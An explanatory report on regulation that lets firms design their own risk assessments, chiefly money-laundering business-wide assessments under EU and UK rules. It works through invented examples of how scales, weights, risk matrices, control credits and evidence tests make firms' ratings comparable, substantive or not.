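# Firms' own risk assessment methods under regulation: comparability and evidence

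## What it means to regulate the risk and leave the method to the firm

Many laws require firms to assess the risks their business creates for others but let them choose how. A bank must assess how criminals could use it to launder money. The operator of a chemical plant must work out what could go wrong in each of its processes. A large online platform must assess how its service affects elections or children. Legislators name the risks or list what the assessment must contain. The firm designs its own method, choosing the scoring scale, the data, the weights and the people who apply them. Regulators of finance, food, chemicals, online services and, most recently, artificial intelligence all rely on the results.

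Firms that choose their own methods can give the same score to very different risks, as an invented but ordinary case shows. A regional savings bank and a money-transfer firm operate under the same anti-money-laundering statute. Both score risk from 1 to 5, call anything up to 2 "low", and report a residual risk of 1. Inherent risk is the risk before a firm takes precautions, called controls, and residual risk is what remains after them. The bank serves local people with salaries and mortgages. It puts its inherent risk at 2, and its method lets good controls remove at most one point, which leaves 1. The transfer firm accepts cash over the counter and sends it abroad, often to countries with weak policing of financial crime. It puts its inherent risk at 5, scores its own controls at 4, and subtracts that to get 1. The bank's method would have given the transfer firm a residual risk of 4.

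Neither firm has broken the law or miscalculated. *When risk-based regulation aims low* (Black and Baldwin, 2012), a study based on work with environmental regulators in Britain and Ireland, distinguishes intrinsically low risks from net low risks. An intrinsically low risk could do little harm even without controls, while a net low risk could do a great deal of harm and is low only because of controls, so a change of management may be enough to raise it. The bank's 1 reflects an intrinsically low risk, or nearly so, and the transfer firm's 1 reflects a net low risk, but someone who sees only the ratings cannot tell them apart.

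### Prescribing actions, outcomes or planning

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify regulation by whether the regulator intervenes when a firm plans, when it acts, or when the results appear. Technology-based regulation prescribes actions, such as fitting a particular pollution filter. Performance-based regulation prescribes outcomes, such as keeping workers' exposure to a chemical below a limit, and lets the firm choose how to achieve them. Management-based regulation requires the firm to do its own risk assessment and planning, which the regulator then oversees.

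American meat plants are an example. Government inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture added a planning duty known as Hazards Analysis and Critical Control Points. The plant draws a flow chart of its production and lists what could contaminate the food at each stage and how likely that is. It finds the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard and sets a limit for each. It decides how and how often to check the limits, writes down what it will do if it breaches one, and keeps records of all this. The department publishes examples but leaves the limits and techniques to the plant.

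Coglianese and Lazer argue that whether such a duty makes sense depends on what the government can do easily. If it can measure the outcome, it should regulate the outcome. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, it can prescribe one solution for all of them. Planning duties suit cases where firms vary and the result is hard to measure. For example, laboratory tests on meat may come back after the meat has shipped, and chemical disasters are too rare to serve as a useful measure. Coglianese and Lazer concede that the conditions that rule out other kinds of regulation also make it hard for the government to say what good management is. As a result, firms tend to design their own methods where outsiders have the least to check them against.

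Planning duties vary widely in how specific they are. Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to show a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using less. The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) rule on chemical accidents lists eight matters that a plant's operating procedures must cover, from initial startup to equipment inspections. Inspectors have little to enforce when criteria are vague, but detailed criteria reduce the flexibility that was the reason for delegating planning to firms.

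Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, had earlier proposed something stricter. Each company would write its own rules, and an agency would approve them or send them back. The company's own inspection group would do most of the policing. If management overruled the group, the group's director would have to tell the agency or face criminal liability. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, explain that this self-regulation is "enforced" in two senses, because the state makes the firm regulate itself and can punish breaches of the rules the firm wrote. They distinguish it from coregulation, where an industry association agrees a code with the government. Much management-based regulation is milder than enforced self-regulation. American meat plants can start using a plan without approval, and Massachusetts firms must write their plans but need not carry them out.

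A third term, meta-regulation, means the regulation of self-regulation. Ojo's *The Growing Importance of Risk in Financial Regulation* gives the example of Basel II, an international accord under which a bank's own internal model can determine how much capital it holds, if the supervisor finds the model adequate. Coglianese and Nash's *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations* likewise describes the government under management-based regulation as a meta-regulator. The term is mostly useful for describing the regulator's job. The regulator's staff examine the firm's system for controlling a risk, and see the risk itself largely through that system.

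### Why delegate, and what can go wrong

The argument for delegation starts from the claim that firms understand their own business better than an inspector can. At one Australian drug factory that Braithwaite visited, the American parent company sent about three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. Some regulators agree that firms often know more than they do. *The Development of Risk Based Regulation in Financial Services* (Black, 2004) reports that Canada's financial supervisor studied banks' own risk frameworks in the late 1990s before designing a new framework of its own, partly because its officials felt that banks often understood risk better than they did.

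But a firm that is more capable of controlling a risk is not necessarily more willing to, as Braithwaite stresses. The hazards that only a specialist would notice are also the ones a specialist can most safely leave out of the plan. Coglianese and Lazer illustrate this conflict of interest with a numerical example. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that a study of its processes will reveal a change worth $1 million to it. The study is worth $100,000 in expectation, and the firm will pay for it if it costs less than that. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will then make the firm spend $2 million on it. The expected value becomes 0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000, so the firm is better off not doing the study.

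Their model generalises the example. Let Cp be the cost of planning and M the firm's payoff from carrying out its plan, which it learns only after planning. Let P1 be the expected penalty for not planning, and P2 the expected penalty for planning and then doing nothing. The firm will carry out the plan if M > −P2, and will plan if E(M) − Cp > −P1, where E(M) is the payoff it expects beforehand. A regulator who can spot a missing document but not a missing safeguard has a positive P1 and a P2 of about zero. Such a regulator will get documents, but will get safeguards only from firms that gain by carrying out their plans. Coglianese and Lazer think that firms most commonly lack sufficient reason of their own either to plan or to act, so both penalties have to be large enough to change what firms do.

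Firms also differ, which is the reason not to give them all the same instructions. The two main American rules on chemical accidents cover more than 25,000 and more than 15,000 facilities, from pharmaceutical plants to public wastewater works. Even among fruit juice makers, the Food and Drug Administration found that no two used the same ingredients, technique and premises. This variety also makes the regulator's work harder. Congress's audit office reported in 2002 that meat inspectors were not consistently recording repeat violations, in part because they had no uniform criteria for what counted as a repeat. Coglianese and Lazer suspect that this problem is inherent in tailor-made plans, since every violation depends on its context.

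Braithwaite argues that letting companies write their own rules also allows a regulator to respond faster. If researchers discover a new industrial carcinogen, the regulator may need years to draft one rule that fits every industry, but it could order all companies to revise their own rules at once. This does speed up the writing, but somebody still has to review what the companies write. Officials in the two largest meat inspection offices estimated that they would need up to five more years to review all the plans in their districts. If firms revised their assessments every year, these reviewers would never catch up. The inspectors stationed in the plants could judge whether a plant followed its plan, but not whether the plan was any good.

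The last claim is that people comply better with rules they wrote. An executive at an international drug company told Braithwaite that if his firm fudged a research result, it was the health department's job to find out. Managers who had drafted the rule would find it harder to say that. Braithwaite also cites organisational research in which people accepted decisions more readily after helping to make them. He expects the effect to weaken if an agency vetoes the firm's draft.

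Against this stands paper compliance, where a firm produces the document and changes nothing else. Baldwin, Hutter and Rothstein, in *Risk Regulation, Management and Compliance*, describe a close relative, "creative compliance", in which firms side-step rules in ways that defeat their purpose. The food-safety record is not encouraging here. When the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and in 42 of those the hazard analysis was incomplete. (The 47 were under 1% of the plants it inspects, so the share may not hold for the rest.)

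Food nevertheless seems to have become safer. *Salmonella* in the department's samples fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product, after the planning duty came in, and illnesses from seven major food-borne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer point out that these before-and-after figures do not account for other causes. The department also set performance standards for *Salmonella* alongside the planning duty, so it is unclear how much the plans contributed to the improvement.

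### Two meanings of "risk-based"

People use "risk-based" to describe both what firms do and what their regulators do. In risk-based supervision, the regulator ranks firms to decide where to send its staff. *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) sets out the usual steps. The regulator sets its objectives and decides how much risk to them it will tolerate. It then assesses each firm's inherent risk and the quality of its management and controls, turns the assessment into a score, and uses the score to allocate inspections.

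A regulator's risk score for a firm is meant to show how far the firm threatens the regulator's objectives, and "low risk" here means low priority. Factors that have little to do with the firm can also affect the score. Black and Baldwin found that departments inside a regulator may talk up their risks to win resources, and that a regulator may label only as many risks "high" as it has the staff to handle.

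A firm's own assessment differs from the regulator's assessment of the firm because it covers what harm the firm could do or suffer and what the firm does about it, but the two influence each other. In English and Irish environmental regulation, firms often carry out the quantitative assessment that the regulator then uses, and financial supervisors count a firm's controls when they score it. A flattering self-assessment can therefore lead to fewer inspections. Black concluded from her study of Canadian, British and Australian financial regulators that their frameworks reduce the danger of relying too much on firms' internal controls but do not remove it. All three regulators also forbade firms to disclose their rankings, so outsiders could not use them as a check.

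Both use the same basic vocabulary. Inherent risk is the risk before any controls, and analysts usually calculate it by multiplying the size of the potential harm by its probability. A control is any measure that reduces the size or probability of the harm; frontier AI developers, who build the most capable general-purpose models, usually call it a "safeguard". Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls. Risk appetite is the amount of residual risk the firm has decided to accept, and it constrains the firm only if set before the firm sees the scores. If the transfer firm accepts no score above 2 and a new destination country scores 3 after controls, the firm must add controls or stay out of that country.

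A firm's risk scores can look more certain than they are. A firm can estimate probabilities from records when incidents are frequent, but not when they are rare or new. In those cases, a "3" may represent a very uncertain judgement.

### Comparability, substance and evidence

A reader who has to decide whether to believe an assessment can put three tests to it.

Two firms' results are comparable when differences between them come from the firms' risks and not from their methods. One way to check is to apply one firm's method to the other firm's facts. In the opening case, this changes the transfer firm's rating from 1 to 4, so the two published ratings are not comparable.

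An assessment has substance if it changes the firm's decisions, controls or spending. The evidence to look for is something the firm did, or stopped doing, because of the results.

Evidence means data, tests or reasoned judgement that a rating can be traced to and that could have led to a different rating. The second condition matters more. A quality manager at a drug company told Braithwaite that his laboratory's strength tests nearly always came back at 100%. He suspected that if a test showed 80%, the staff would assume an error and write down 100%. If he was right, the laboratory's complete file of results was not evidence, because no batch could fail. So he slipped weak samples in among the ordinary ones to see whether anybody would report them.

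An assessment can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Suppose a trade association gives its members a spreadsheet that turns customer numbers by country into a rating. The members' ratings are comparable in the sense that the method cannot cause the differences between them. But the assessments lack evidence if somebody guessed the country weights, and they lack substance if the members file the spreadsheet and change nothing.

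Under the Massachusetts toxics law, by contrast, about 80% of surveyed facilities reported making at least some of the reductions that their planning had identified. This is evidence of real action, though it relies on the firms' own reports. The plans were confidential, so no outsider could compare them or trace their reasoning.

An assessment can also have evidence without comparability or substance. A bank might draw 500 past transfers at random, have investigators re-examine them, find that its monitoring missed many suspicious ones, and raise its own risk rating as a result. If no other bank has run such a check, the new rating is not comparable with other banks' ratings. If the monitoring budget stays the same, the exercise has no substance either.

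### Who decides what in five regimes

The table shows how five regimes divide the work. When the check happens matters as much as who does it. A bank needs approval before it may use an internal model to calculate its capital requirements, whereas a supervisor may first read a firm's money-laundering assessment years after the firm wrote it. Who pays the checker also matters. Coglianese and Lazer warn that private certifiers probably have an incentive to go a little easier on the clients who hire them, and large platforms in the European Union hire their own auditors.

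| Regime | What the rule fixes | What the firm chooses | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money laundering (EU and UK) | A duty to assess the whole business, and the factors to consider, such as customers, countries, products and delivery channels | Scale, weights, data, and how far controls offset inherent risk | The firm's supervisor, usually afterwards; often the firm's own auditors |
| Bank capital (Basel accords) | The minimum capital ratio, and the formulas that turn a bank's estimates into risk weights | The internal model that produces the estimates | The banking supervisor, before the bank may use the model and again later |
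| Hazardous industries (US chemical plants) | A hazard analysis of each process, written operating procedures, and an audit every three years | The technique of analysis and most of the controls | Workplace-safety and EPA inspectors; the firm's own auditors |
| Online platforms (EU Digital Services Act) | A yearly assessment of listed systemic risks, including illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights and minors | How to measure severity and probability, and which countermeasures to take | An independent auditor that the platform pays; the European Commission |
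| Frontier AI (EU and California) | In the EU, a duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks; in California, a duty to publish and follow a safety framework | Largely the capability thresholds, the tests and the safeguards | The European Commission's AI Office; California's attorney general |

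## Designing a money-laundering risk assessment

Money launderers need banks, payment firms, lawyers, estate agents and others to make the proceeds of crime look like lawful income. The worldwide standard for these firms' risk assessments is Recommendation 1 of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body whose rules most countries have agreed to follow. The recommendation requires countries to make firms identify, assess and reduce their own risks of money laundering and terrorist financing.

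Regulation 18 of the Money Laundering Regulations 2017 requires British firms to assess their money-laundering risk. They must consider their customers, the countries where they operate, their products and services, their transactions and their delivery channels (such as branches, apps or agents). They must keep a written record and give the assessment to their supervisor on request. The regulation does not set a scale, weights or formula. The United States has proposed, but not yet adopted, a rule that would make such an assessment an explicit general duty.

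In the European Union, Article 10 of Regulation 2024/1624 applies from 10 July 2027. According to a law firm's summary on the legal commentary site Mondaq, it requires firms to assess their risks of money laundering and terrorist financing, of failing to apply targeted financial sanctions (which freeze the assets of named people and companies), and of customers using the firm to evade those sanctions. Firms must take account of the Regulation's lists of risk factors, EU and national risk assessments, publications by authorities, and information on their customers. Supervisors can excuse a sector from individual written assessments if its risks are clear and well understood, but they cannot excuse banks or other financial institutions.

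The Regulation also tells the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) to specify the minimum content. AMLA's *Consultation on the draft Guidelines on business-wide risk assessment* (2026) opened in April with four minimum requirements, meant for a village notary as much as for a multinational bank. Mondaq's *AMLA’s BWRA Consultation* summarises them:

1. A business overview, covering the firm's structure, customers, products, delivery channels, countries and governance.
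2. An assessment of inherent risk across those areas, with documented reasons for the weights.
3. An assessment of the quality of controls, meaning both their design and how well they work.
4. An assessment of residual risk, which then leads to action.

AMLA published the final guidelines on 2 December 2026 (Abbott Pugh, 2026, *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes*). *Risque anti-blanchiment*, an article in the Luxembourg business publication Paperjam, describes them as a common method for the whole EU that will require firms to show how their controls actually reduce their risks. The details below follow the April draft, so anyone building an assessment should check them against the final text.

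The common method, at least in the draft, is a shared sequence of four steps, and each firm still chooses how to calculate its ratings. Two firms can therefore complete all four steps and reach opposite ratings from the same facts.

### Scope and business units

The compliance officer draws up the assessment and management approves it. They first have to decide which parts of the firm to assess together. Under AMLA's draft, firms would consider whether separate business areas need separate assessments, which they would then combine into one for the whole entity.

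Assessing all of a firm's units together can hide a small, risky one. Suppose a bank has 98,000 household customers, none of them high-risk, and 2,000 foreign companies, of which 1,900 are high-risk. Only 1.9% of the whole bank's customers are high-risk, compared with 95% of the corporate unit's. But separate assessments cost more, and some would contain almost nothing. The European Banking Federation's *EBF feedback on AMLA draft guidelines on Business-wide risk assessment* (2026) points out that some branches do only back-office work and have no customers. It is reasonable to assess units separately when their customers, products or controls differ enough to change the rating.

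Groups of companies face the same decision on a larger scale. Under the draft, a parent company must make its branches and subsidiaries use a common method, and must then consolidate their results. This makes ratings within the group easier to compare. But because a group may contain banks, insurers and securities depositories, the European Banking Federation wants the common method to be only a high-level framework. *AML Package* (2026), a response from AMAFI, the French association of financial-market firms, adds that the legally designated parent may not control the other companies or know their business well.

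The bankers also asked AMLA whether "consolidation" means adding up the subsidiaries' assessments or analysing the group's risks together. If a launderer splits a large sum between accounts at three subsidiaries, each may see only modest transfers and rate its risk as low. Adding up the three low ratings will not reveal the pattern, but analysing the combined transactions might.

Firms must also decide whether to assess sanctions risk in the same exercise or separately, and the draft allows either. A manufacturer with audited accounts and no cash sales may pose little risk of money laundering but still trade with a company that a sanctioned person secretly owns. A single blended score would hide the sanctions risk. Scoring the two risks separately avoids this but requires a second set of factors and data.

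### Risk factors and the data behind them

Under AMLA's draft, firms first analyse how laundering could happen in their own business, then look at customers, products and transactions, delivery channels, and countries. Annexes II and III of the Regulation list features that suggest lower or higher risk under these headings.

These lists mostly suit the assessment of one customer or transaction, as the European Banking Federation stresses. In a business-wide assessment, a firm has to measure how common each feature is, and the result depends on what it counts. If 2% of customers send 40% of the money that goes abroad, the exposure looks much smaller when the firm counts customers than when it counts money. Value is usually the better measure for laundering, but a firm that looks only at value may miss terrorist financing, which can involve small sums.

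The draft points firms to the figures that supervisors will use to score them, such as the total number of customers and the number of individual customers per country. According to Mondaq's *AMLA Publishes Draft RTSs*, that scoring does not rely on firms' self-assessments. If all firms used these figures, their inputs would be comparable even if their formulas were not. Both trade bodies want firms to use only the relevant figures, and AMAFI gives the example of an investment firm that serves only professional clients and so has no retail data to report. This seems fair. The bankers' request to count client relationships instead of customers would reduce comparability more. A couple with a joint account may be two customers but one relationship, so two banks with identical clients could report different totals.

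The data also go out of date. Abbott Pugh notes that under AMLA's separate guidelines on monitoring customers, a change of ownership may trigger a review, even for customers with little activity. If a firm does not notice that a client company has passed to an owner in a high-risk country, its customer and country scores will be too low, whatever formula it uses.

Scoring factors one by one can also miss combinations. Suppose two firms each have 1,000 customers, of whom 100 pay in cash and 100 send money to high-risk countries. In one firm these are different people, while in the other the same 100 people do both, which is much closer to how a launderer would behave. The two firms' factor tables are identical. To capture the difference, firms also have to assess scenarios, such as "a customer pays in cash at an agent and sends the money abroad the same day", and count how often each occurs.

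### Scales and risk matrices

The draft lets each firm choose how many rating levels to use, and a less complex firm may write a mostly qualitative assessment. Three levels are easier to apply consistently, while five can show an improvement too small to change a three-level rating. The definition of each level matters more than the number. Two assessors can easily disagree about whether a firm has "significant exposure to high-risk countries". They are less likely to disagree about whether more than 10% of its transfers by value go to countries on a given list, and an outsider could apply the same definition to another firm. However, 9.9% and 10.1% then get different ratings, and a manager who knows this may try to keep the share just below the threshold.

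A firm should also avoid scoring its products relative to one another. If every firm gives its riskiest product a 5 and its safest a 1, a savings bank and a cash-transfer firm will both report a 5, but the two scores won't be comparable.

Official risk assessments provide a partial outside check on firms' ratings. Under the draft, a firm must explain any ratings that differ from those "expected" in the Regulation's annexes or in EU and national assessments. AMAFI objects that the annexes contain no expected ratings, and fears that firms will copy a perceived standard instead of examining their own business. That could happen, especially in firms that would rather not explain themselves to a supervisor. But without the requirement, a firm could rate a recognised danger as low without giving a reason.

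Many firms score risk by rating likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two, or by looking up the pair in a coloured grid called a risk matrix. Mondaq's *Business-Wide Risk Assessment (BWRA)* reports that the Cyprus Bar Association issued guidance in July 2026 calling for clear criteria for likelihood, impact and scoring at the firms it supervises. Clear criteria help, but they do not make it safe to multiply the scores.

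The scores are ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. The firm could relabel its top level 10 instead of 5 without changing the order of the levels, but this can change how the same risks rank when likelihood is multiplied by impact. A risk with likelihood 5 and impact 2 scores 10, which is less than the 12 of a risk with likelihood 3 and impact 4. After the relabelling, the first risk scores 20 and ranks above the second, which still scores 12.

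The errors can be large. Suppose a firm gives likelihood a 2 for a yearly chance of 5 to 20% and a 5 for anything above 80%. It gives impact a 3 for harm of €100,000 to €1 million and a 4 for €1 million to €10 million. In this invented case, the matrix ranks the smaller risk well above one that is ten times as large:

| Risk | Chance in a year | Harm if it happens | Product of scores | Expected harm |
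|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fraud through agents | 90% | €150,000 | 5 × 3 = 15 | €135,000 |
| Large laundering scheme | 15% | €9 million | 2 × 4 = 8 | €1,350,000 |

The tenfold bands for impact make this worse, but a matrix with equal bands can also fail. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, shows this with a two-by-two grid. Likelihood and harm each run from 0 to 1, and the grid splits both at 0.5. A risk below 0.5 on both axes is rated low, and a risk above 0.5 on only one is rated medium. If likelihood and harm always add up to 0.75, so that likelier risks do less harm, a risk with likelihood 0.4 and harm 0.35 is rated low, and its expected harm is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. A risk with likelihood 0.6 and harm 0.15 is rated medium, but its expected harm is only 0.09. Every medium risk in this example has a lower expected harm than every low one, so a firm that dealt with the medium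 risks first would be dealing with the smaller risks first.

Cox concludes that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps under 10%. They perform worst when frequent events tend to be small and rare ones large, which may well be the pattern in money laundering.

A matrix can still be used for rough sorting, because a sensible one will never rank a risk below another that is both less likely and less harmful. A firm with real figures for frequency and value should keep and compare those figures. A firm that has only judgement should treat its scores as labels, and should not conclude anything from a score of 15 being higher than a score of 8.

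### Weights and aggregation

A hypothetical payment firm signs up customers through corner shops and operates mostly in one low-risk country. It scores its customers 4 for risk, its products 3, its delivery channels 5 and its countries 2. A score below 2 is low, 3.5 or more is high, and anything between is medium.

With equal weights, the average is (4 + 3 + 5 + 2) / 4 = 3.5, which is high. If the firm instead gives customers 40% of the weight, products 30%, channels 10% and countries 20%, the average falls to 3.4, which is medium. If channels get 40% and the other three get 20% each, it rises to 3.8.

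Equal weights prevent a firm from tilting the result through its choice of weights, but they count minor factors as much as major ones. Under AMLA's draft, firms should use judgement, giving more weight to the factors that most affect their exposure and documenting why. The European Banking Federation accepts that firms should document their method but does not want them to have to justify every parameter in detail. In the example, a low weight on the worst factor is enough to change the rating from high to medium, so a reader should want that weight explained. It also helps to know whether the firm set the weights before it saw the scores.

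Some firms may prefer to take their weights from data, such as where their past reports of suspicious transactions came from. These weights look more objective than they are, because a firm finds suspicious transactions where it searches for them. If a firm doesn't monitor the corner shops, it will file few reports about them and give them a low weight.

A firm can rate overall risk by the average of its factor scores or by the highest one. The average responds when any score changes, but it lets low scores offset a high one. Strong controls in a firm's other channels do not stop someone from laundering money through a corner shop. Averaging also assumes that the ordinal scores are equally spaced, which nobody has established.

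Taking the highest factor score avoids the cancelling and needs only the order of the scores. But it ignores the other scores, so a firm with one 5 and three 1s gets the same result as a firm with four 5s, and a single mistaken score can decide the whole assessment. The draft also says that no single factor should disproportionately drive the outcome. A firm that uses the highest score would have to argue that that factor's influence is proportionate, and the European Banking Federation has asked AMLA for more guidance on what that means. One compromise is to average the scores but never let the result fall more than one point below the highest, which would give the payment firm a 4.

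### Rating controls and residual risk

A control can fail because it is badly designed or because staff ignore it. Under AMLA's draft, firms would check for both problems and explain how each control reduces a risk in practice, using evidence such as audits and test results, though the banks want softer wording on evidence. Firms often express the result as a percentage, and its meaning depends on what they measured. A firm with 12 of the 20 controls on a checklist could call its controls 60% effective, but this does not mean that they stop 60% of laundering. Firms do not know how much laundering they miss. A better basis for the percentage would be a test, such as the share of planted suspicious transactions that staff caught.

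The European Banking Federation objects to linking each control to one risk, because a control such as staff training affects many risks and several controls may address the same one. It wants firms to be able to explain the effect of their controls as a whole. This approach reflects how controls work, but it makes their combined effect harder to estimate. Suppose identity checks catch half of all launderers and transaction monitoring also catches half. Together they catch 75% if they work independently, but they may catch only 50% if both rely on the same false customer records and so miss the same people.

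There are several ways to combine the control rating with inherent risk:

- **Subtraction** is the simplest. It assumes that one point of controls cancels one point of risk, which is how the money-transfer firm in the opening example got from 5 to 1.
- **A percentage reduction** keeps the riskier of two firms on top if their controls are equally good. But it treats an ordinal score as a quantity, and a large percentage pushes nearly every score into the lowest band.
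- **A cap** limits how much controls can take off. This is prudent when the evidence for them is poor. Once a firm reaches the cap, however, further improvements to its controls no longer show in the rating.
- **A lookup matrix** sets out the answer for each combination, for instance that high inherent risk with strong controls is medium. An outsider can see and dispute every cell, and the firm can rule out any move from high to low. It is as coarse as any other matrix, so risks near the edge of a band can still end up in the wrong order.

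The order of the calculation also matters. Suppose one business area has an inherent risk of 5 and no working controls, and another has an inherent risk of 1 and controls that are 80% effective. A firm that averages first gets an inherent risk of 3 and controls that are 40% effective, which leaves a residual risk of 1.8, or low. A firm that calculates each area separately gets residual risks of 5 and 0.2. Averaging first hides the fact that the effective controls are in the low-risk area. The bankers asked AMLA to clarify whether firms should assess residual risk by category or only overall, and this example is a reason to assess it by category first.

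### One firm, two ratings

Suppose the payment firm applies two methods to the same scores of 4, 3, 5 and 2. With Method A, it averages the scores to 3.5, treats its controls as 60% effective and gets 3.5 × 0.4 = 1.4, which is low. With Method B, it takes the highest score, 5, subtracts one point for controls, the most the method allows, and gets 4, which is high.

The methods differ in how they aggregate the factors and in how much credit they give to controls. Mixing the two choices shows what each contributes:

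| | Controls remove 60% | Controls remove at most one point |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the factors (3.5) | 1.4, low (Method A) | 2.5, medium |
| Highest factor (5) | 2.0, medium | 4, high (Method B) |

Neither change alone moves the rating from low to high. Starting from Method A, switching to the highest factor adds 0.6 points, and switching to the one-point cap adds 1.1. Making both changes adds 2.6, because a percentage reduction takes more off a higher score. Each rule's share of the gap therefore depends on the order of the changes. The rule for controls accounts for 1.1 points if the firm changes it first and 2.0 if it changes it second.

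A reader given only the final rating of "low" cannot tell how the firm reached it. The factor scores and the inherent rating make this much easier to work out. The highest factor score is 5 and the overall inherent score is 3.5, so the firm must have averaged the factors. Both methods rate the inherent risk as high, but under Method A the rating then drops two bands to low. The whole drop comes from the 60% effectiveness figure, so that is the figure to ask for evidence on. At this inherent score, any effectiveness above about 43% would have given a low rating.

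It also helps to test extreme scores. Under Method A with 60% credit, a firm that scores 5 on every factor gets 5 × 0.4 = 2.0, just inside medium. Every other set of scores gives a low rating. So once the firm has chosen 60%, the factor scores have almost no influence on the final rating, and the work of scoring the factors is not evidence for that rating.

Method B fails in the opposite direction. One factor scored at 5 always gives a high residual risk, even if the other three are at 1 and the controls are excellent. The firm could double its spending on monitoring without changing the rating. Method B is more cautious than Method A, but its residual risk of 4 is not necessarily more accurate. To find out which method is closer to the true risk, someone would have to test how many suspicious transactions get past the firm's controls.

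### Risk appetite and actions

The firm then compares its residual risk with its risk appetite. If the payment firm accepts nothing above medium, it has to act under Method B but not under Method A. A limit such as "no residual score above 3" is hard to interpret without knowing the method. A limit on something the firm can measure directly keeps its meaning even if the firm changes its formula. For example, the firm could allow no more than 5% of transfers by value to go through agents it has not inspected in the past year. A single overall limit is easier for a board to follow, and a firm can use both types.

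According to Mondaq's summary of the Cypriot guidance, the results of the assessment should determine the firm's risk appetite. A board can hardly set limits without knowing what risks the firm runs, but on a literal reading it would set them only after seeing the firm's scores. A more sensible reading is that the board uses this year's results to set next year's limits, and checks this year's results against the limits it already has. Sanctions need different treatment, because freezing a listed person's assets is a legal obligation and a firm cannot decide to tolerate a few breaches.

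When a result exceeds the limit, the firm can improve its controls, reduce its exposure or leave the business. The draft requires it to set priorities and put the remedies in place in good time. The European Banking Federation wants the assessment to name only the priorities and leave the details to the firm's policies and procedures. This would avoid duplication, but a reader must then be able to trace each priority to a named person, a deadline and a budget. Mondaq's note on the consultation lists several common problems, including assessments that firms review every year but don't use to improve controls.

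The choice of method also affects which remedy looks worthwhile. Suppose the payment firm stops using most of its corner shops and its channel score drops from 5 to 3. Under Method B, the highest factor is now the 4 for customers, so the residual score falls from 4 to 3 and the rating from high to medium. Under Method A, the score falls from 1.4 to 1.2 and the rating stays low. A manager who wanted to keep the corner shops could cite Method A to argue that dropping them would achieve nothing.

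The firm has to update the assessment after a change like this, and also when outside events significantly affect its risks. The Cypriot guidance recommends a review at least once a year. The European Banking Federation asked AMLA to confirm that a review may end with no substantive change if the firm documents it and management approves. That result is legitimate if the reviewers looked at new data, so the record should show which figures they updated and how much each would have had to change to alter the rating.

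## Judging a firm's money-laundering assessment

A firm with a sensible method can still reach the wrong rating if its figures are wrong or nobody has tested its controls. The payment firm in the earlier example got a low residual risk because it treated its controls as 60% effective. A supervisor deciding whether to believe that rating has to find out where the 60% came from, which could be a test, an auditor's report, or the opinion of the person who runs the controls.

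### Kinds of evidence

Supervisors can ask for five main kinds of evidence. In the table, an alert is a transaction that monitoring software has flagged. Staff examine it and either close it or report it to the authorities.

| Evidence | Example | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure data | Value of transfers to each country in the past year | How much business the firm does where laundering is more likely | Whether any of it was criminal, and whether the controls work |
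| Tests of controls | A second look at a random sample of closed alerts | How often the control fails on the cases tested | Cases that never reached the control |
| Audit findings | A report that customer files lack proof of ownership | Whether staff follow the firm's procedures | Whether the procedures would stop a launderer |
| Outcomes | Suspicious activity reports, police requests, convictions | Some of the cases the firm caught or missed | How many it missed |
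| Documented expert judgement | Written reasons for rating a new product as high risk | Why the firm chose a rating when it had no data | Whether the expert is right |

Exposure data support a firm's inherent risk rating, and tests of its controls support its control rating. If a firm is asked about its monitoring and replies that it has few customers in high-risk countries, it has given evidence for its inherent risk rating rather than its control rating.

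Tests do not need large samples. Suppose a bank draws 60 closed alerts at random and finds that staff were right to close all of them. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The bank can therefore be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 5%, whether it closed ten thousand alerts that year or ten million.

But the sample contains only alerts, so it can't show what the software missed. For that, the bank has to sample transactions the software did not flag, where suspicious ones are much rarer. If one in a thousand is suspicious, a sample of 60 will contain none about 94% of the time, so finding none is very little evidence that the software missed nothing. The bank has to sample thousands of transactions or plant suspicious ones of its own.

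Expert judgement is often the only evidence available for a new product. It is useful if the expert makes a claim that could turn out to be false. For example, someone can check "Medium, because we expect under 5% of users to send money abroad" after six months. Users' behaviour can't disprove "Medium, based on professional experience", because that rating makes no prediction about what they will do.

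### Why outcomes are a poor check

A firm's risk rating can't be checked against how much laundering took place, because nobody knows that figure for any firm. Fraud victims usually notice the loss and complain, but successful laundering looks like ordinary business, and the customer has every reason to keep quiet.

Firms do count their suspicious activity reports, which they must file with the authorities when they suspect a crime. The number of reports R depends on three things: the number of laundering transactions L, the share d of them that the firm detects and reports, and the number of innocent transactions F that it reports as well. So R = L × d + F. The firm knows only R, and the same R can come from very different firms, as these invented figures show:

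| | Laundering transactions (L) | Share reported (d) | Innocent transactions reported (F) | Reports filed (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 100 | 20% | 30 | 50 |
| Firm B | 100 | 60% | 140 | 200 |
| Firm C | 250 | 20% | 0 | 50 |

Firm B files four times as many reports as Firm A, although criminals use both equally. Firm C files as many reports as Firm A but has two and a half times as much laundering. A supervisor who ranked the three firms by number of reports would rate Firm B the riskiest, even though it is the best at detecting laundering.

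Trends in the number of reports are no easier to interpret. If Firm A doubles its detection rate to 40%, its reports rise from 50 to 70. If half of its launderers then notice and leave, the reports fall back to 50, so the count doesn't reflect the firm's considerable success.

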